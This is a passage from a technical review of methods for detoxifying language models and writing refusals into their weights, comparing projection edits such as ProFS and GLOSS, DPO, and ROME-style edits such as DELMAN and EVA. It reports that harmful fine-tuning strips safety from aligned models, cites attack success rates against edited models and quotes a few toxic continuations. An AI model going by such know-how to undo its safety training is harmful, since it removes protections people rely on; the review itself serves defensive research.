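A list of bad words contains some words with innocent uses. One of the directions that GLOSS removes from GPT-J promotes "males", "Females" and "Sex", along with a word for female anatomy. Removing it could affect medical writing or ordinary reporting about men and women, and perplexity on Wikipedia text would probably not reveal the loss. The other direction that Duan and colleagues print for GPT-J promotes "albums", among other words. Their lists for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B are identical to those that *GloSS over Toxicity* gave for OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B, so at least some of the lists are probably misattributed.

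The list also omits harm expressed in ordinary words. For example, when a prompt broke off after "Get your head out of your", the original Qwen3-14B supplied a vulgar word and scored 0.855 for toxicity. The edited model wrote "your posterior and get to work!" and scored 0.011, although the insult is the same. Given a prompt about a man who "shoved his hand", the edited Qwen3-4B continued "into her chest and pulled out a heart", which scored 0.002. Detoxify responds largely to explicit language, so the test misses much of the same harm as the ranking.

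Tests designed for implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping without slurs, show the gap more systematically. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) scored the output of Pythia-1B, a small open model, with a classifier trained on implicit hate. The expected maximum toxicity, which is the average score of the most toxic continuation of each prompt, was 0.548 without a defence. A word filter reduced it only to 0.450, while DPO reduced it to 0.401 and the paper's own method, which works on the influence of training examples, reduced it to 0.245. The gap was small in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), where the decoding method DExperts had no failures on RealToxicityPrompts and failed on 1.5% of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate.

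Reducing implicit toxicity can also raise perplexity sharply. *CausalDetox* (2026) describes a method that intervenes on selected attention heads. On a dataset of implicit hate, its mildest listed setting for Llama-3-8B gave a toxicity of 0.263 and a perplexity of 13.3. The strongest lowered toxicity to 0.099 but raised perplexity to 78.

Duan and colleagues say that any toxicity signal, including classifier scores, could replace the word list. A different signal would help only if the pool contained a direction for implicit toxicity, which depends on the preference pairs. If the pairs differ mainly in swearing, the candidate directions will mainly capture that.

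### Finding the directions from gradients

Singh and colleagues identify toxic words by their effect on a whole text instead of looking them up. They let the model continue 2,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, then score each continuation with a classifier. Next, they mask one token at a time and score the text again. A token counts as toxic if masking it lowers the score by more than a set amount.

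For each toxic token y, they take the final-layer embedding h from which the model predicted it and compute the gradient of log π(y) with respect to h. They scale the gradients to length 1, stack them as rows and use SVD to find the k strongest directions, which define P. While the model runs, they replace h with

h − βPh

where β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the toxic component to remove. This is a form of steering, but the token scores are linear in h, so multiplying the output matrix by I − βP would have the same effect and make it a permanent edit.

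Singh and colleagues chose gradients to find causes of toxicity, not just correlates. But at the final layer, the gradient is e_y − ē(h), the toxic token's output vector minus the model's average output vector. Moving h along this direction makes that token more likely by construction. The subspace therefore still consists largely of toxic vocabulary, although the classifier selects the words in context.

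On Mistral-7B, the gradient method reduced toxicity from 50.39 to 31.39 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 34.78 for ProFS. Using both reduced it to 29.68. Perplexity rose from 7.71 to 9.19 with the gradient method alone and to 9.23 with both. Combining the methods plausibly helps because a projection at the end also removes toxic content that comes from outside the blocks ProFS edited.

On GPT-2 medium, toxicity fell only from 54.25 to 53.93. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size, but ProFS reduced the same model's toxicity to 24.49, so GPT-2 medium has toxic directions that an edit can remove. The strength or position of the intervention seems a more likely cause.

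Another version, tested on Mistral, steers the model only when a classifier predicts a toxic continuation, whereas a permanent weight edit is always active. This version had lower toxicity (28.60) and lower perplexity (8.58) than steering at every step.

### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

All these methods assume that the unwanted behaviour has directions of its own. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of such directions for safety in general. The study covered five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each in a base and an aligned version.

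One study subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights, used SVD to find the strongest directions of this difference, and treated these as a candidate safety subspace. It then fine-tuned one copy of the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. From each resulting weight change Δ, it kept only the part inside the subspace, PΔ, and added that part back to the aligned model. If the subspace were specific to safety, this projection should preserve much of the effect of harmful training and little of the effect of mathematics training.

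In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, keeping the top quarter of the directions preserved more of both the gain in mathematics and the increase in harmfulness than keeping random directions did. The aligned model solved 13% of a set of school mathematics problems, and full fine-tuning raised this to 36%. Keeping the top quarter gave 21%, compared with 17% for random directions. Harmfulness, which a language model graded from 1 to 5, rose from 2.80 to 4.07 with full harmful training, to 3.29 with the top quarter, and to 3.05 with random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions, whatever its purpose.

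The figures for the three largest models are less even. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the top quarter gave a harmfulness of 1.56, compared with 1.40 for random directions, while the accuracies were 74% and 75%. A subspace partly specific to safety would produce this pattern. But mathematics training raised that model's accuracy by only seven percentage points, so a difference in usefulness would have been hard to see.

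The next test is closer to what a developer would want to do. The team fine-tuned the aligned models on a mix of 20% harmful data and 80% mathematics, then tried to filter out the harm by removing the candidate directions from the weight change. Harmfulness and usefulness fell together. Removing the strongest alignment directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones, without improving safety any further. With half the directions removed, Qwen-2.5-3B kept about a third of its gain in mathematics and about 40% of its rise in harmfulness, though the paper's table leaves it unclear whether these were the stronger or weaker half. In the two models the team checked, general knowledge stayed stable and refusals of harmless requests were few, so neither lost knowledge nor excessive refusal explains the result. The findings also held for a model the team had made safe with DPO.

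Ponkshe and colleagues then looked for a safety subspace anywhere in the weights by comparing the main directions of different updates. Updates from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training, not with those from alignment. Similarly, embeddings of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with those of mathematics prompts than with those of other harmful prompts.

These overlap scores could easily miss a small distinct component. If two subspaces of 100 dimensions share 99 directions, their overlap is 0.99, yet the remaining direction might separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. ProFS and GLOSS are designed to isolate this kind of small difference by subtracting matched texts and removing what they have in common. The filtering experiment is stronger evidence than the overlap scores because it measured behaviour.

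Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Safety at One Shot* that safety has some low-dimensional structure. They found that the gradient of a safety example is concentrated in a few directions, which point almost opposite to the gradients of harmful training. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 95.5% of harmful requests, and training on one selected refusal for 10 epochs reduced this to 0%. The repair left performance on ordinary tasks almost unchanged, but those tasks don't measure over-refusal. Even if the safety signal is low-dimensional, it can lie in directions that other abilities also depend on.

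### How both findings can be true

The studies define unwanted behaviour differently. Offensive vocabulary is a limited set of words with similar output vectors, and a model can usually replace them without losing the rest of the sentence. A harmful answer to a dangerous question may contain only ordinary words. The model needs the same knowledge and reasoning to produce it as to produce a useful answer, and it has to understand the request to refuse it. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a subspace can capture swearing, but not safety.

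GLOSS removes 5 to 14 directions from a model's existing weights, which it finds by contrasting matched texts. Ponkshe and colleagues instead filter the change made by later training, using directions from the difference between two versions of a model. Their subspaces are much larger. For a weight matrix in Llama-2-7B with 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest subspace has 40 directions, and the one spanning the top quarter of directions has 1,024. Ponkshe and colleagues did not test whether projecting a few contrastive directions out of the original weights reduces toxicity.

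Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a direction can work for a particular model and set of prompts. They dispute the stronger claim that safety has its own stable subspace, which developers could edit without affecting what the model has learned. The evidence for GLOSS supports only the weaker kind of claim, and only for explicit toxicity. If a developer trains an edited model further, the old directions may no longer fit.

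### Checks before accepting an edit

It is useful to check whether the directions stay the same when the data change. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* for methods that identify safety-relevant weights or neurons instead of directions. Across ten datasets, the share of selected components common to all ten was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, one method's share fell from 0.62 to 0.16 once the researchers excluded neurons that also mattered for harmless queries. Checking with fresh samples from the same source can make the results look too stable. In one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding another sample from the same source reduced the overlap by 3.3%, while adding a dataset from a different source reduced it by 23.7%.

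A developer should therefore compute the subspace again from pairs of a different origin. If Q_1 and Q_2 are matrices whose columns are the two sets of k perpendicular directions, the overlap is

‖Q_1ᵀQ_2‖² / k

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about k/d for unrelated ones, or 0.002 for 8 directions in 4,096 dimensions. A low value means that the edit depends on one dataset's topics or style.

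The edit also needs to outperform a control that removes other directions. Random directions are the minimum control, but strong directions with low toxicity scores make a harder test because removing them disturbs the model more. Removing the chosen directions should reduce toxicity much more than either control does, and raise perplexity no more. The comparison is worth repeating for several starting layers because moving the start by one layer can change perplexity sharply. In Mistral-7B, Duan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 231.7 when the edit began at layer 2 and 9.7 when it began at layer 3.

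The final tests should not depend on the signal that selected the directions. If a word list was used to rank them, the output should be scored with a classifier for implicit toxicity, and a person should read a sample of it. Duan and colleagues scored only the first 10 tokens of each continuation, too few to show whether a sentence turns abusive later. Longer outputs would also reveal repetition, which appears in several of their printed examples. Prompts about medicine, sex education and discrimination can show whether the edit has removed vocabulary that the model needs. A separate test of whether the model refuses harmful requests would be needed before calling it safe as well as polite.

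## Editing and DPO compared on toxicity, data and lost ability

Most direct comparisons of DPO with projection edits come from the researchers who proposed the edits. Uppaal and colleagues compared DPO with ProFS on five models. Duan and colleagues compared DPO with ProFS and GLOSS on six models, including GPT-J, the only model in both studies. Both teams used 2,000 preference pairs for DPO and 500 for the edits, and scored continuations of the RealToxicityPrompts challenge prompts with Detoxify.

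### Five older models

Each cell of the table gives the model's score untreated, after DPO and after ProFS, in that order. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100. The last column is the average score on seven tests of reasoning and question answering, where higher is better.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Seven-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 / 36.4 / 26.8 | 29.7 / 29.9 / 32.5 | not tested |
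| Mistral-7B | 42.5 / 36.4 / 30.4 | 7.5 / 7.5 / 8.0 | 64.2 / 64.6 / 63.2 |
| Mistral-SFT-7B | 33.5 / 24.0 / 26.0 | 8.2 / 8.4 / 8.8 | 63.6 / 63.7 / 63.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.5 / 45.3 / 43.5 | 14.7 / 14.4 / 13.8 | 51.6 / 51.6 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 45.3 / 43.7 / 37.4 | 13.2 / 14.0 / 14.5 | 51.9 / 52.5 / 52.5 |

With a quarter of the data, ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models. In GPT-2 medium it removed 44% of the measured toxicity, compared with 24% for DPO. Neither method reduced toxicity much in OPT. DPO did better in Mistral-SFT, the only model in the table that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which makes it the most like a released chat model. This is only one model and the gap was two points, but it suggests that the other four results may not carry over to chat models.

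ProFS reduced fluency more than DPO did. It raised perplexity by 7% to 10% in every model except OPT, whose perplexity fell under both methods. DPO raised perplexity by 2% or less in three models and by 5% in GPT-J.

The averages across the seven tests barely change, and the paper concludes that neither method significantly affects ability. Two of its averages for Mistral-7B do not match the individual scores, so the table above gives recalculated ones, which put ProFS 1 point below the untreated model instead of 0.6. The individual scores also show a small but consistent loss. ProFS lowered accuracy on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, by 0.6 to 2 points in all four of the larger models. Mistral-7B lost 3 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending to a passage,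 rose in all four models and offset some of these losses in the averages.

Uppaal and colleagues also measured GPT-2 medium's fluency in another way, by computing the perplexity of its generated text under a larger model, GPT2-XL. The perplexity was 18.5 for the untreated model and 19.0 after either DPO or ProFS. But repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model that has begun to repeat itself can still get a low score.

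### How many pairs each method needs

The next table gives the toxicity of GPT-2 medium after training or editing with different numbers of pairs. The untreated model scores 48.0.

| Pairs | After DPO | After ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| 20 | 47.5 | 38.7 |
| 50 | 47.4 | 30.6 |
| 100 | 46.1 | 28.6 |
| 500 | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 1,000 | 37.6 | 26.6 |

ProFS with 20 pairs came within about a point of DPO with 500, but its results are unreliable with so few pairs. With 5 to 20 pairs, the standard deviation between runs was 4 to 7 points, and ten pairs gave a worse average than five. Fifty pairs seems a more sensible minimum for GPT-2.

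Uppaal and colleagues say that DPO needs orders of magnitude more data to perform similarly to ProFS, but DPO never matched ProFS in their tests. DPO's toxicity score did not improve between 500 and 1,000 preference pairs, and it fell only to 36.4 with 2,000. Toxicity fell faster at first with ProFS and also reached a lower final level, but only the first difference is clearly about data.

GLOSS needs somewhat more data. On Llama-3.1-8B, Duan and colleagues measured a toxicity (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.384 after editing with 100 pairs and 0.279 with 200, while DPO reached 0.275 with 2,000. Using a tenth as many pairs still greatly reduces the work when people have to write or check each one.

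The saving in computing time is similar. With 500 pairs on GPT-2 medium, DPO took 187 seconds and ProFS took 16. Both used about 10 gigabytes of memory on the graphics card, but ProFS used nearly twice as much ordinary memory as DPO. The time saved matters little for a model this small, since DPO needs only about three minutes. The timing also leaves out the search for k and the starting layer, which requires editing the model several times and scoring each version's output. ProFS needs such a search more than DPO does, because a poor choice can ruin the model.

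### Newer models and a second set of prompts

Duan and colleagues tested more recent models and added about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, which are longer than those in RealToxicityPrompts. They also measured repetition using the entropy of short word sequences in the model's output, where lower entropy means more repetition. "Self-check" in the table refers to Self-Examination, which does not change the model's weights. The model judges its own output, tries again up to three times if it finds the text harmful, and then declines to answer.

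| Model and method | RealToxicityPrompts | PolygloToxicityPrompts | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untreated | 0.452 | 0.614 | 10.60 | 5.41 |
| DPO | 0.392 | 0.376 | 11.28 | 5.41 |
| ProFS | 0.317 | 0.388 | 12.47 | 5.25 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 0.134 | 11.38 | 5.35 |
| Self-check | 0.243 | 0.142 | 10.62 | 5.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untreated | 0.427 | 0.643 | 9.71 | 5.44 |
| DPO | 0.275 | 0.293 | 10.71 | 5.28 |
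| ProFS | 0.296 | 0.183 | 11.59 | 4.24 |
| GLOSS | 0.245 | 0.161 | 11.16 | 5.17 |
| Self-check | 0.248 | 0.175 | 9.71 | 5.44 |

GLOSS had lower toxicity than DPO on both sets of prompts in all six models. ProFS beat DPO in four of the six models on each set. On Llama, ProFS had higher toxicity than DPO on the first set (0.296 against 0.275) and clearly lower toxicity on the second (0.183 against 0.293), while on Qwen3-8B it was lower on the first set and higher on the second. Duan and colleagues write that both edits "substantially outperform" DPO, which is true of GLOSS but overstates the results for ProFS.

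The loss of fluency is more consistent. ProFS left every model with higher perplexity and more repetition than DPO did. On Llama, entropy fell from 5.44 to 4.24 after ProFS, a sign that the edited model often repeats itself, but only to 5.28 after DPO. GLOSS damaged the models less than ProFS, but its perplexity was also higher than DPO's on all six models.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Duan and colleagues don't report a spread, but ProFS's toxicity in the study by Uppaal and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.023 on the same scale. The gap of 0.021 between DPO and ProFS on Llama could therefore be due to chance. The later paper's toxicity figure for DPO on GPT-J may also be a typo. It is 0.367, compared with 0.437 in the earlier paper, although the two papers give the same toxicity for the untreated model and ProFS, and the same perplexity for all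 three. Dropping the first 4 from 0.4367, which rounds to 0.437, would give 0.367. If that is what happened, ProFS beat DPO on GPT-J as well.

The self-check results raise a different doubt, about whether changing the weights is worthwhile. The self-check roughly matched GLOSS on RealToxicityPrompts in both models, without using pairs or worsening perplexity. But it uses extra computation for every answer, and because refusals get low toxicity scores, the scores don't show how often the model fails to answer. The check may still be the better choice for a company that serves the model itself. It won't be for a developer who releases the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the check.

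The decoding method DExperts also reached a much lower toxicity (13.9) than DPO or ProFS on GPT-2 medium, but GPT2-XL's perplexity on DExperts' output was 26.4, compared with 19.0 for ProFS.

### Whether DPO had a fair trial

DPO did much better on GPT-2 medium when Lee and colleagues trained the model on about 6,000 pairs. It reduced toxicity by 54% and raised perplexity by 7.6%, and the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped with the real ones at least as much as before. ProFS reduced the same model's toxicity by 44% and raised its perplexity by 9.4%.

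Lee and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, so their percentages are not strictly comparable with the ProFS results. But DPO reduced toxicity by only 24% in the ProFS comparison, and a gap that wide suggests that the training there did not achieve all that DPO can.

In the ProFS comparison, DPO raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 0.16, while ProFS raised it by 2.80, so DPO could have changed the model more before raising perplexity as much as ProFS did. A fairer test would compare toxicity at equal perplexity. Lee and colleagues did this for steering by scaling their toxic vectors until perplexity was close to that of the DPO model. Toxicity was 0.208 with DPO and 0.245 with steering. However, Yang and colleagues report that another form of steering, which imitates DPO by spreading activation shifts across the model, reduced toxicity more than DPO while preserving perplexity.

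Uppaal and colleagues did not match the damage in this way, but their test of different layers allows a rough comparison. Editing only layers 10 to 20 of GPT-2 medium cut the edit's increase in perplexity by three quarters, and toxicity was 32.0, still lower than the 36.4 after their DPO run. It is unknown whether toxicity would also be lower than after a DPO run trained until perplexity reached 32.5, and the results of Lee and colleagues make it doubtful.

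The design may instead favour DPO on perplexity, because the prompts in its training pairs come from WikiText-2, the same source as the text on which both teams measure perplexity. Tuning on continuations of such prompts could keep a model's perplexity on WikiText-2 low even if its fluency elsewhere suffers. Measuring perplexity on unrelated text, such as fiction or forum posts, would be an easy way to check.

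Neither study shows how the methods compare on the models people use most. The largest model in either has 14 billion parameters, and Duan and colleagues say that larger ones remain to be explored. They also scored only ten tokens of each continuation. Nearly all the models are base models, which readily continue a toxic prompt because they have been trained only to continue text. No comparison on a frontier model appears to have been published, and outside researchers could not run one on a closed model because editing requires access to the weights.

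### Preferences beyond toxicity

Developers usually tune models to be both helpful and harmless, not only to avoid toxic language. Uppaal and colleagues compared editing and DPO on this broader goal using HH-Golden, a dataset of conversations in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. They tuned one copy of Mistral-7B with DPO and edited another, using 500 preference pairs for each, and had GPT-4o mini score the answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, harmlessness and detail. The edited model's answers beat the original model's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the DPO model's answers.

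This is the most surprising result in the paper, because a projection can only remove things, and it isn't obvious that removal would make a model more helpful. The lead over DPO is too small to rely on. In a test with 200 prompts, for example, each figure would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The two models were also compared only with the original, not with each other. The 500 pairs used here are a quarter of what DPO had in the main toxicity comparison, where it already had too little data.

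The judge is another weak point. Uppaal and colleagues report that it agreed with the dataset's labels 93.2% of the time. But the preferred answers in that dataset come from GPT-4 and the others do not, which makes them easier to tell apart than answers from two versions of Mistral.

PKU-SafeRLHF allows a finer breakdown because it sorts harmful requests into 19 categories. The edited Mistral beat the original in all of them, with win rates from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity. All 19 rates are even percentages, which suggests 50 prompts per category. In that case, 56% would mean 28 wins out of 50, which could easily be due to chance. There is no DPO figure for comparison.

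An answer can also win without being safer. One prompt was a request for help with a fraudulent banking site. The original model wrongly replied that encryption makes this impossible. The judge preferred the edited model's reply, which said the user would probably succeed but would also probably get caught.

### Changing a moral judgement

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested editing on moral judgements instead of toxic language. Ripa and Davies used GPT-4 to write about 1,200 short statements based on four ethical theories. Each statement joins an action to a judgement, and the edit has to replace the usual judgement with a perverse one. After a successful edit, GPT2-XL completes "Cheating on an exam illustrates" with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They chose perverse replacements because they reasoned that a method that can make a model less ethical could also make it more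 ethical.

The comparison covers ROME and four other methods. Two of them, SERAC and IKE, also come from the editing literature but leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC sends relevant inputs to a second model, and IKE puts examples of the new judgement in the prompt. The other two are low-rank adapters and ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. The table gives the share of cases in which the new judgement became the model's top answer.

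| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Low-rank adapters | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

ROME did well until the action was described in different words. The simplest rank-one edit, (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k · k), shows why. Here k is the key for the original action. A reworded action has a different key k′, and the change it receives is

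(v − Wk) × (k · k′)/(k · k)

If the two keys have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.3, the reworded action gets 30% of the intended change, which may not be enough to make the new judgement the top answer. ROME's full formula also uses the inverse of the keys' covariance matrix to adjust for how the model's keys usually vary, so the exact share differs, but it still depends on how well the two keys match. Changing the verb doesn't change the action, so the key stays the same. Training adapters doesn't depend on one phrase in this way.

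Ripa and Davies conclude that editing methods beat fine-tuning but not adapters. The comparison with fine-tuning is weak, because their fine-tuned baseline often failed on the same sentence it was trained on, which looks like a training problem rather than a limit of the method. The comparison with adapters matters more for alignment, where the aim is almost always a change that holds across wordings. All the methods scored almost perfectly on leaving neighbouring judgements unchanged, but Ripa and Davies consider their measure of this limited.

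The study did not include DPO, and its adapters were trained to produce a target word rather than to learn a preference. It also tested only which word the model predicts next, and a model that completes a sentence with "creativity" might still advise a student not to cheat. The experiments date from 2024 and cover one main model, with a small trial of ROME on Llama-2-7B.

### Imitating one expert's judgement

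A person's way of evaluating things is a harder target. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B score business proposals as each of nine experts would, on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They compared prompting, low-rank adapters and AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that restricts each change to interfere less with what the model already knows. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

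Averaged over the nine experts, accuracy was 16% with a plain prompt, 27% with examples in the prompt, 29% after editing and 33% with adapters. Editing beat adapters for five experts, but by at most 5 points, whereas adapters beat editing by 26 points for one expert and 12 for another.

Lin and colleagues describe editing as a way to make small adjustments when the model is already close to the target, and fine-tuning as a way to make larger ones. The average gains fit this description. The first edit raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, the best average was 25.4% after six edits, and further edits did not reliably help. The results for individual experts fit less well. Adapters had a large advantage over editing for the two experts furthest from the untreated model, but also for the second closest. The expert that gained the most from editing, 24 points, was also far from the untreated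 model.

Unexpectedly, edits based only on the expert's background did better for seven of the nine experts than edits that also included the expert's stated criteria, in one case by 13 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgement is tacit and that people's descriptions of their own criteria may be rationalisations after the fact.

The 29% average for editing across the nine experts may slightly overstate its accuracy. It is higher than the average at any fixed number of edits, so the number of edits probably varied between experts, and choosing it by test accuracy would favour editing. When experts rescored some proposals three months later, they repeated their original score only 37.5% of the time, though that percentage could come from as few as eight scores. If it is roughly right, neither method had much room to improve.

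### When each method suits

A projection edit is a good first choice when the unwanted behaviour is explicit language, the weights are available and the developer has at most a few hundred preference pairs. It also suits unreliably labelled pairs, since swapped labels hardly affect it. GLOSS looks like the better version to start from, since it produced lower toxicity and less damage than ProFS in every model Duan and colleagues tested. The developer should expect perplexity to rise by several per cent and should check longer outputs for repetition before using the edited model.

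DPO is the safer choice for a model that has to write well, provided there are several thousand clean pairs and time to train properly. It also suits adding or strengthening a quality, because a projection cannot move a model towards the preferred text. The win rates on HH-Golden are weak evidence that editing can do more than this limit implies, but its lead is small and comes from a single judge, which is not enough to base a decision on.

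ROME and similar editing methods can make a narrow change with a fixed wording from very few examples. They are poorly suited to teaching a principle that has to hold however a user phrases the question, and adapters have worked better for that.

A developer who can try both methods will learn more by comparing curves than by comparing one score for each. The developer can save the DPO model at several points in training, make several edits with different layers and values of k, and plot toxicity against perplexity for each method. The curves then show which method produces the less toxic model at a level of damage the developer can accept.

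## Writing refusals into the weights

A projection edit only removes content, so it can't teach a model to refuse. ROME can add content, and *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) adapts its approach into a safety method that takes a harmful word as the input and a refusal as the answer. *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models that also read images and tests it on more language models. For text, the two papers describe essentially the same method. They report identical scores for the two models they both test, so *EVA* is not a replication of *DELMAN*.

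### The key of a harmful word

The method starts from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a benchmark for testing refusals. A GPT-4 model picks out the word or phrase that makes each request harmful, such as "hack" or "bomb", and writes several varied sentences containing it (five in DELMAN). The method then runs these sentences through the model being edited and, at a chosen layer, records the word's key in ROME's sense, the whole list of coefficients.

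Averaging a word's keys across sentences removes much of the influence of the individual sentences. For example, if the key is (1, 0.4) in one sentence and (1, −0.4) in another, the average is (1, 0). DELMAN's formula for the key leaves out one of the matrices in the feed-forward blocks of Llama-type models. EVA's formula includes that matrix, which an implementation needs.

The edits target words because an attacker can surround the same request with very different text. Wang and colleagues argue that the request must still refer to the harmful thing, explicitly or implicitly, and that the model's representation of it should stay much the same. This argument is more convincing for explicit references. If a request describes something without naming it, the edit has no word to match and can work only if other words have similar keys.

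### A value that leads to a refusal

The next step finds what the value matrix should write when it receives this key. The weights stay frozen. The method replaces the block's output at the harmful word with a trainable vector v, and adjusts v by gradient descent to minimise

−log P_v(refusal | harmful request) + λ KL(P_v(· | neutral prompt) ‖ P(· | neutral prompt))

P_v is the model's probability distribution with v in place, and P is the original model's. The first term favours one fixed refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises any change in the answer to a neutral prompt. DELMAN uses prompts of the form "What is X?", where X is the harmful word. It sets λ to 0.0625 and takes 25 gradient steps.

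The harmful request and the neutral prompt contain the same word, and the same v replaces the output at that word in both. So v alone can't distinguish a request for instructions from a request for a definition. The later layers have to do that by combining v with the rest of the text, and the gradient steps search for a v that makes this possible. DELMAN's loss does not cover other harmless uses of the word, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

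The edit works much better when it teaches the model one refusal for every request. When Wang and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give a detailed refusal tailored to each request, one attack succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 0.75% for the fixed refusal. Chat quality was almost the same. They suggest that changing so few weights can reliably produce one response but not hundreds of different ones. However, a model edited to give the fixed refusal doesn't explain why it refuses.

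### Solving for the weight change

The edit must now make the value matrix W write each v when it receives the matching key. Let K be a matrix with the harmful keys as its columns, V a matrix of the values found for them, and K_0 a matrix of keys from ordinary text. The method looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖ΔK_0‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K − V‖²

The first term measures how much the edit disturbs ordinary outputs, and the second how far the harmful words remain from their refusal values. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(C + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, and therefore

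W_edited = W + RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

R = V − WK is the difference between the target values and the values the model currently produces. C = K_0K_0ᵀ is the covariance term, calculated in advance from Wikipedia text. The formula comes from MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once.

The covariance term protects the outputs that ordinary text depends on. If ordinary keys are often large along some direction, C is large there too, and the inverse shrinks the change in that direction. The edit can change the weights freely where ordinary keys are small. DELMAN gives C a weight of 15,000, which in MEMIT's scheme counts ordinary text as 15,000 typical keys, compared with at most 200 harmful keys.

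Both papers first state a stricter problem, in which the edited matrix must produce every refusal value exactly. The formula does not solve that problem, as the EVA paper acknowledges. It balances the two terms, so the edited outputs fall somewhat short of their targets.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which returns each key unchanged. The harmful word has the key k = (1, 0), and the value that leads to a refusal is v = (0, 1). The gap is R = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Ordinary text makes little use of the first coordinate and much more of the second, so C has 0.1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

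Adding kkᵀ to C makes the diagonal entries 1.1 and 4. Then kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹ is (1/1.1, 0), or about (0.91, 0), and the edited matrix has rows (0.09, 0) and (0.91, 1). It maps the harmful key to about (0.09, 0.91), which is most of the way to the target.

If the diagonal of C is instead 1 and 4, ordinary text depends ten times as much on the first coordinate, so the multiplier falls from 0.91 to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the edited output is only (0.5, 0.5). Harmful words are therefore harder to edit when their keys resemble those of ordinary text.

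As with ROME, the edit changes the outputs for other keys in proportion to their overlap with the edited key. With the original C, the edit adds 0.91 × (−1, 1) to the output for (1, 0). The key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so 60% of that change is added to its output, which moves from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.05, 1.35). The key (0, 1) has no overlap, so its output stays the same.

In this example the large second entry of C has no effect, because the harmful key has no second coordinate. In general, the share of the gap R that the edit adds for any key k′ is

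kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose the harmful key is (0.8, 0.6), which partly overlaps with the direction that ordinary text uses most. The simplest rank-one edit, which has no covariance term, would apply 60% of the change to the ordinary key (0, 1). Including the covariance term C reduces that to 2%, while the harmful key still gets 87%.

In practice, the method spreads the change over neighbouring layers and changes the earlier ones less. It edits layers 7 and 8 in both Llama-2 and Vicuna, a chat model with weak safety training. This choice of layers comes from work on editing facts.

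### How far the edit spreads

The edit has to affect harmful words outside its list without affecting harmless ones. In both papers, editing a model for one category of harm often also made it refuse requests from other categories. To explain this, the researchers plotted the keys of harmful words in two dimensions using principal component analysis and found that keys from different categories and datasets overlapped.

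The plots are weak evidence for a shared representation of harmful intent, because they contain only harmful words. If ordinary nouns and verbs fall in the same region, the overlap reflects something more general, and the edit could affect those words too. Plotting harmless words of the same frequency and part of speech would be an easy way to check this. A two-dimensional plot also shows very little of a key with thousands of coordinates.

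Choosing the wrong words lowers the edited model's MT-Bench score. The edited Llama-2-7B scored 6.31 when GPT-4o selected the words, but 5.39 when Llama-2-7B selected its own, only 55% of which matched GPT-4o's. With words from Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model that matched 92% of GPT-4o's selections, the score was 6.12, so the method doesn't depend on a closed model.

The image version of EVA shows that an edit that matches too much can damage a model's general ability. A vision-language model turns an image into a series of tokens, and EVA edits the one that receives the most attention from the harmful word. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this lowered a general ability score from 56.9 to 55.5, while editing a random image token lowered it to 10.4. On InternVL3.5-8B, editing the three tokens that received the most attention lowered the score from 69.1 to 19.7. Attacks almost never succeeded after either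 of these last two edits, but the models were no longer useful.

### Training selected layers

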